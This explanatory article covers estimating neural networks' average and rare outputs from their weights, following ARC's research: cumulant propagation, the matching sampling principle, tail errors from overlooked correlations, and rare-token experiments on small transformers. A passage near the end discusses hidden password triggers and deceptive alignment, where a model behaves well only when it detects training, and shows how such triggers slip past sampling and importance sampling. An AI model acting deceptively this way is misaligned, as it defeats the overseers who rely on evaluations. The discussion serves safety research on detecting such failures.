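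Wu and colleagues tried a similar form of training, which they call mechanistic distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher by comparing their outputs on sampled inputs. Wu and colleagues instead used cumulant propagation to estimate the average difference between the two networks' outputs directly from their weights, then adjusted the student by gradient descent to reduce that estimate. Both networks had four hidden layers, with 16 units per layer in the teacher and 8 in the student, and the teacher's weights were random. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary sampling at a comparable number of operations per step.

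Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their algorithms have good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. But the networks were also very narrow, and cumulant propagation is less accurate in narrow networks even with random weights. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, but one could do so by training wider students and measuring the error of the estimate at each stage of training.

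### Separating structure from randomness

Wu and colleagues do not expect their current method to work throughout training. They propose treating the weights of a trained network as the sum of a structured component, which training has selected for low loss, and a random component. An estimator would calculate the effects of the structured component and apply the default only to the random one. They take the idea from what Tao calls the dichotomy between structure and randomness in mathematics.

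A small example shows how this could work. As before, two units that read the same n independent inputs of variance 1, with weights aᵢ and bᵢ, have a covariance of Σ aᵢbᵢ. Suppose training has added a shared pattern v, with Σ vᵢ² = 1, to weights that started out random:

aᵢ = rᵢ + αvᵢ and bᵢ = qᵢ + βvᵢ,

where rᵢ and qᵢ are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Multiplying out gives

Σ aᵢbᵢ = αβ + Σ rᵢqᵢ + βΣ rᵢvᵢ + αΣ qᵢvᵢ.

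With 256 inputs and α = β = 0.5, the first term is 0.25. If v is independent of the random weights, the other three are typically about 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, with random signs. An estimator that uses v calculates the first term and presumes the rest are zero, for a typical error of about 0.08. This error shrinks as the number of inputs grows, as it does in a random network. An estimator that ignores v estimates the whole sum as zero, and its error is about 0.25 at any width.

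The weakness is the assumption that v is unrelated to r and q. The starting weights were random, but training computes its changes from the current weights, so the pattern it adds depends on those starting weights. If v points in the same direction as r, then Σ rᵢvᵢ is about 1 and the third term is about 0.5, twice as large as the term the estimator calculated.

This is one reason why ARC expects to need the training trajectory, the record of how the weights changed. The trajectory includes the starting weights and each later change, so in principle one can calculate how they are related, instead of having to guess from the finished weights alone how to divide them into structure and randomness. Wu and colleagues leave the details to future work.

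### The conjecture that arguments can match sampling

Behind this programme is a general conjecture, which Neyman and colleagues (2025) at ARC, in *Competing with sampling*, call the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that does at least as well as sampling when it receives a suitable explanation of the particular network's structure. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, its estimate should satisfy

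(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output,

which is the squared error expected from 1/ε² random samples. The estimator must also be mechanistic. Neyman and colleagues use this word for what Christiano and colleagues called deductive, as opposed to sampling, and they still have no formal definition of it. The explanation can be as long as the list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it.

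In the setup so far, the explanation could just contain the answer. To prevent this, Neyman and colleagues give the network a second input, called the context, and ask for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The same explanation has to work for every context, and the estimator has to do as well as sampling on average across contexts.

Their argument for the conjecture starts with a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Presuming independence gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a difference this large can't be due to chance, so they conclude it must have a structural cause. For example, different gates may reuse the same inputs, which would make them correlated. The explanation can then include this correlation, and the estimator can correct for it.

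Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and an average of 0.49 over 1,024 random outputs is unremarkable. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, the estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it presumes that the circuit outputs 1 on half of the rest. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. In this approach, the estimator has to presume randomness only for what it doesn't have time to compute.

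The conjecture is ambitious. Wu and colleagues note that it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play. It also relies on something like the no-coincidence conjecture, since it assumes that any difference too large to be chance has an explanation of reasonable length. It is hard to test on any single network, because if an estimator does worse than sampling, Neyman and colleagues can always attribute the failure to an incomplete explanation.

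Even if an explanation exists, it may be impossible to find. Neyman and colleagues propose a second version of the conjecture, called "train and explain", to address this. They conjecture that every training procedure has a corresponding explaining procedure that receives the same random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data, and takes about as long to run. It would build up the explanation as training builds up the network. At worst, this would roughly double the cost of training, which they consider well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

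This version partly addresses the worry that someone could use cryptography to hide how a network works. The finished weights might reveal nothing, but the explaining procedure would have access to every choice that went into them. Because it relies on that access, this version is much less useful to an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights, or to anyone studying a model whose developers kept no record of its training.

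ARC has little evidence from trained networks so far. Neyman and colleagues report progress towards matching sampling in cases including random networks and trained two-layer networks. ARC calls its result for wide random networks "an early step". In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's returning executive director describes finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks as "an ambitious bet".

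## What the default does to estimates of rare outputs

Missing a correlation may barely change an estimate of a network's average output but make an estimate of a rare output badly wrong, because the probability of an extreme output depends steeply on how widely the errors spread, and correlations change that spread.

### Small correlations and extreme events

Take 1,000 error terms with mean zero and equal variances, and measure their sum in units of the standard deviation it would have if they were uncorrelated. Suppose the network produces a forbidden output whenever the sum exceeds 5. If the sum is Gaussian, presuming independence gives this a probability of about 3 in 10 million. But if every pair of terms has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the sum is

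1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99,

so its standard deviation is 3.3. A sum of 5 is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is about 6.6 per cent. The default estimate is too low by a factor of more than 200,000, although it is exactly right about the average of the sum, which is still zero.

| Correlation of each pair | Standard deviation of the sum | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 |
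|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0005 | 0.71 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 1.05 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.066 | 0.0013 |

A correlation of 0.0001 raises the standard deviation by only 5 per cent, but it triples the chance of exceeding 5 and makes exceeding 10 about a hundred times more likely. For a Gaussian with variance v, the chance of exceeding a high threshold t is roughly e^(−t²/2v), so an error in v changes the exponent by an amount that grows with the square of t. Negative correlations, which training can produce when it makes errors cancel, make the default estimate far too high.

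### Safeguards that fail together

Many failures require several things to go wrong at once. Suppose a developer puts four safeguards around a model and each misses 1 per cent of harmful requests. If the safeguards fail independently, all four miss a request with probability 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that one harmful request in 1,000 is in a language that none of the safeguards can handle, and that their other misses are independent. The probability that all four miss is then

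0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009⁴ ≈ 0.001,

which is 100,000 times higher. A fifth safeguard of the same kind would cut the independent estimate to 1 in 10 billion and leave the true figure at about 1 in 1,000.

A test on 10,000 harmful requests would reveal this, since about ten would get past all four safeguards. A rarer shared cause is harder to find. If only one request in 100,000 is in the unfamiliar language, the default estimate is still 1,000 times too low, but any two safeguards miss the same request only about 10 per cent more often than they would if their misses were independent. Detecting that excess in a single pair takes about four million requests. Testing all four safeguards together is more efficient, because with 300,000 requests there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one gets past them all.

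Christiano and colleagues describe how an estimator should correct for a relation between bits in a circuit. If the output is 1 only when k apparently unrelated bits all equal 1, the estimate should be about 2⁻ᵏ. Given an argument that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimator should double that estimate. One such pair makes little difference, but if thirty bits are all copies of a single bit, the true probability is 1/2 and the default estimate is about one in a billion.

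*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives an example of how large these errors can be. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. A random filling satisfies any one of these 27 constraints with probability about 1 in 1,070. If we presume the constraints are independent, the expected number of valid grids is 0.00003. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹, so the default underestimates the probability that a random filling is valid by a factor of about 10²⁶.

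Wu's second estimate starts from fillings in which all nine boxes are correct, presumes independence only for the rows and columns, and gives 15,218 grids, which is still far too low. Most of the remaining error comes from an easily missed relation. If three side-by-side boxes and two of the three rows through them are correct, the third row must be correct too. Allowing for this, and for the same relation among columns, raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹. Counting exactly how often three such rows are all correct, and presuming independence only between rows and columns, gives 6.7 × 10²¹, which is almost exactly right. The default can therefore work even for an event this rare, but only after someone has found the strong relations.

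### Billiard balls that never meet

Christiano and colleagues describe a pool table where fifteen balls start on the left half. This example has a relation that matters only in the tail. Their estimate treats the balls as independent, so each pair's chance of colliding at any moment doesn't depend on what happened before. Under this assumption, the balls' remaining bias towards the left half decays exponentially with time.

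The true bias eventually decays much more slowly. A ball that starts out moving almost parallel to the dividing line takes a long time to reach it. If all fifteen balls move this way and start at different enough distances from the line, they never collide and all stay on the left. The range of starting directions that keeps a ball at roughly the same distance from the line for t seconds shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the probability that all fifteen balls start within that range is proportional to 1/t¹⁵.

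Any exponential decay eventually falls below 1/t¹⁵. Suppose that the bias under independence is e⁻ᵗ and that the aligned paths add exactly 1/t¹⁵. After 20 seconds these are 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so the aligned paths are negligible. After 200 seconds they are about 10⁻⁸⁷ and 3 × 10⁻³⁵, so the default underestimates the bias by a factor of about 10⁵². The default still accurately estimates the probability that most of the balls are on the left, which is 50 per cent to more than thirty decimal places.

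The default fails in the tail because it doesn't account for what a long run without collisions implies about whether the balls will collide later. Balls that haven't collided for 200 seconds are probably on parallel paths and will keep missing each other. No feasible simulation would include such a run, so an analyst has to find this pattern by thinking about the geometry of the table.

### Rare outputs of small language models

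Wu and Hilton compared several ways to estimate the small probability that a transformer's top prediction for the next token is a given target token. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words, Spanish words and a fill-in-the-blanks prompt. In each distribution, they drew the tokens independently. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, which is usually too few for ordinary sampling to produce the target even once.

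Wu and Hilton classify two of the methods as activation extrapolation. Both run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values or output scores, and use that distribution to calculate the probability of the rare output, so they don't need to find an input that produces it. The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score and treats this gap as Gaussian.

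The other method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, presumes independence. It takes the list of 512 numbers that the model computes just before it scores the tokens, and splits it into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder. Wu and Hilton define the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated across the sampled inputs. They then presume that the parts are fully independent, so they can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. About 65,000 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would make the target the top prediction.

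The gain depends on how evenly the two parts influence the output. Suppose each is a single standard normal number and the event has probability 10⁻⁹. If only one part matters, recombining them does not help, and the method needs about a billion runs. If the event depends on their sum, about 32,000 runs are enough. If one part has twice the weight of the other, the method needs about 100,000 runs.

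Wu and Hilton compared these methods with importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the target appears only when two particular tokens, each with probability 10⁻⁴, occur together, so that its true probability is 10⁻⁸. If we raise the probability of each token to 1/2, a quarter of the inputs produce the target. We weight each of these by the ratio of its original probability to its new one, (10⁻⁴/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁸, and taking a quarter of that gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸. One version in the experiments adjusts the probability of each token separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also favour combinations of tokens.

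The table gives each method's average loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
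| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

None of the methods is precise. Wu and Hilton also measured squared errors on a logarithmic scale, and for the four-layer model these imply that the best constant guess is typically off by a factor of 14, Quadratic Logit Decomposition by a factor of 9, and the better version of importance sampling by a factor of 5. Even these figures are optimistic, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other target tokens. Nobody would have those probabilities for outputs that sampling cannot reach.

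The experiments also provide direct evidence about the independence assumption. When Quadratic Logit Decomposition was given many more runs, its loss fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling. More runs should remove the error that comes from an uneven split, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to a poor independence assumption. The two parts are uncorrelated by construction, so the remaining dependence must be of a kind that correlation does not measure.

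Importance sampling did best in these experiments but might not on every rare event. It relies on finding inputs that produce the output, which was often feasible in small models with random tokens as inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that it would fail on a model that computes SHA-256, because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, while presuming independence would still work. The experiments also don't test the default at every layer, because Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses data from sampled runs and presumes independence only once, near the output. All the events were single tokens, whereas a dangerous output would more likely involve a long text or a series of actions.

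Both approaches can miss a hidden trigger. Suppose a model produces a forbidden output whenever its input contains a certain password, which happens once in 100 million inputs. A sample of 65,000 ordinary inputs almost certainly does not include the password, so the recorded activations may contain no trace of its effect for the method to recombine. Importance sampling also misses it unless the search happens to find the password. Wu and Hilton are concerned about a similar case, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it finds signs that it is in training. They suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a range of inputs broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. But this needs an estimator that remains accurate when a single mechanism causes nearly all the failures.

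### Rare outputs of random networks

An estimator that works from the weights does not depend on which inputs happen to be sampled. Wu gives the example of a network that computes ReLU(x − 10) for a standard normal input x. Its output is non-zero with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so sampling can't distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero. Covariance propagation can distinguish them because it calculates directly with the Gaussian distribution of the input.

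Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events in random networks with four hidden layers and 256 units per layer. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The estimator tracked cumulants up to order 3 and used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Its relative error is the root mean square error divided by the root mean square of the true probabilities.

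For probabilities 100 times below 1/N, or about 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 per cent. Ordinary sampling with N runs would have a relative error of about 1,000 per cent, because it usually returns zero, but a single occurrence of the rare output makes its estimate a hundred times too high. Always guessing zero has a relative error of 100 per cent. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all the baselines until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about 2 in 100 million. At the smallest probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

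One baseline measured the mean and variance of the last step's input by sampling and treated that input as Gaussian. Its results hardly changed when the mean and variance were calculated by cumulant propagation instead, so most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Measuring the third cumulants by sampling helped, but not as much as calculating them from the weights.

For a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and a small third cumulant κ, the chance of exceeding t is approximately

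Gaussian chance + (κ/6)(t² − 1)φ(t),

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. If κ is 0.1, the chance of being above the mean falls from 50 to about 49.3 per cent, but the chance of exceeding 5 triples. Relative to the Gaussian value, the correction grows roughly as t³. Further out, the fourth and higher cumulants start to matter as well, which may be why an estimator that stops at the third eventually fails.

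These results go beyond what the theorem for wide random networks guarantees. For cumulants up to order 3, the theorem's bound on the mean squared error is of order 1/n³. Ignoring constants, that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0002 at width 256, a hundred times larger than a probability of 2 in a million. An estimator could meet this bound by returning zero for every rare event. A small squared error does not ensure that an estimate of a tiny probability has the right order of magnitude. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error is only 10⁻²⁰, although the estimate is too high by a factor of 10⁹⁰. For this reason, Wu and Hilton chose a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate.

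### Checking an estimate that sampling cannot reach

A search for failures can still prove an estimate too low, because the combined probability of the failing inputs it finds is a lower bound on the true probability of failure. If an estimator returns 10⁻¹² and a search finds failing inputs with a combined probability of 10⁻⁹, the estimate is at least 1,000 times too low. If the search finds nothing, the estimate could still be wrong.

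Analysts can also test the same assumptions on more common events. For the 1,000 terms with pairwise correlations of 0.0001, the sum exceeds 2 on 2.8 per cent of inputs, compared with 2.3 per cent under independence. Ten thousand runs are usually enough to detect this difference and to show that the variance of the sum is about 10 per cent higher than independence implies. An excess that grows as the threshold rises suggests that estimates at even higher thresholds will be much too low. However, this test would not reveal a password that affects only one input in 100 million.

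An analyst could also compare estimators that make different assumptions, for example by tracking higher cumulants or splitting the activations along a different direction. If the estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, they may have missed the same mechanism. Researchers can also test estimators on small models where billions of runs provide the true answer, as Wu and Hilton did, though an estimator that works there could fail on a larger model with mechanisms that the small ones lack.

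These checks leave some doubt about the independence assumption itself, and for a very rare event that doubt can matter more than the estimate. Suppose presuming independence gives a failure probability of 10⁻¹², but the analyst thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an overlooked common cause makes it 10⁻⁴. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 10⁻¹² + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

Refining the first estimate from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵ would not change this result. Only evidence about the common cause could lower it substantially.
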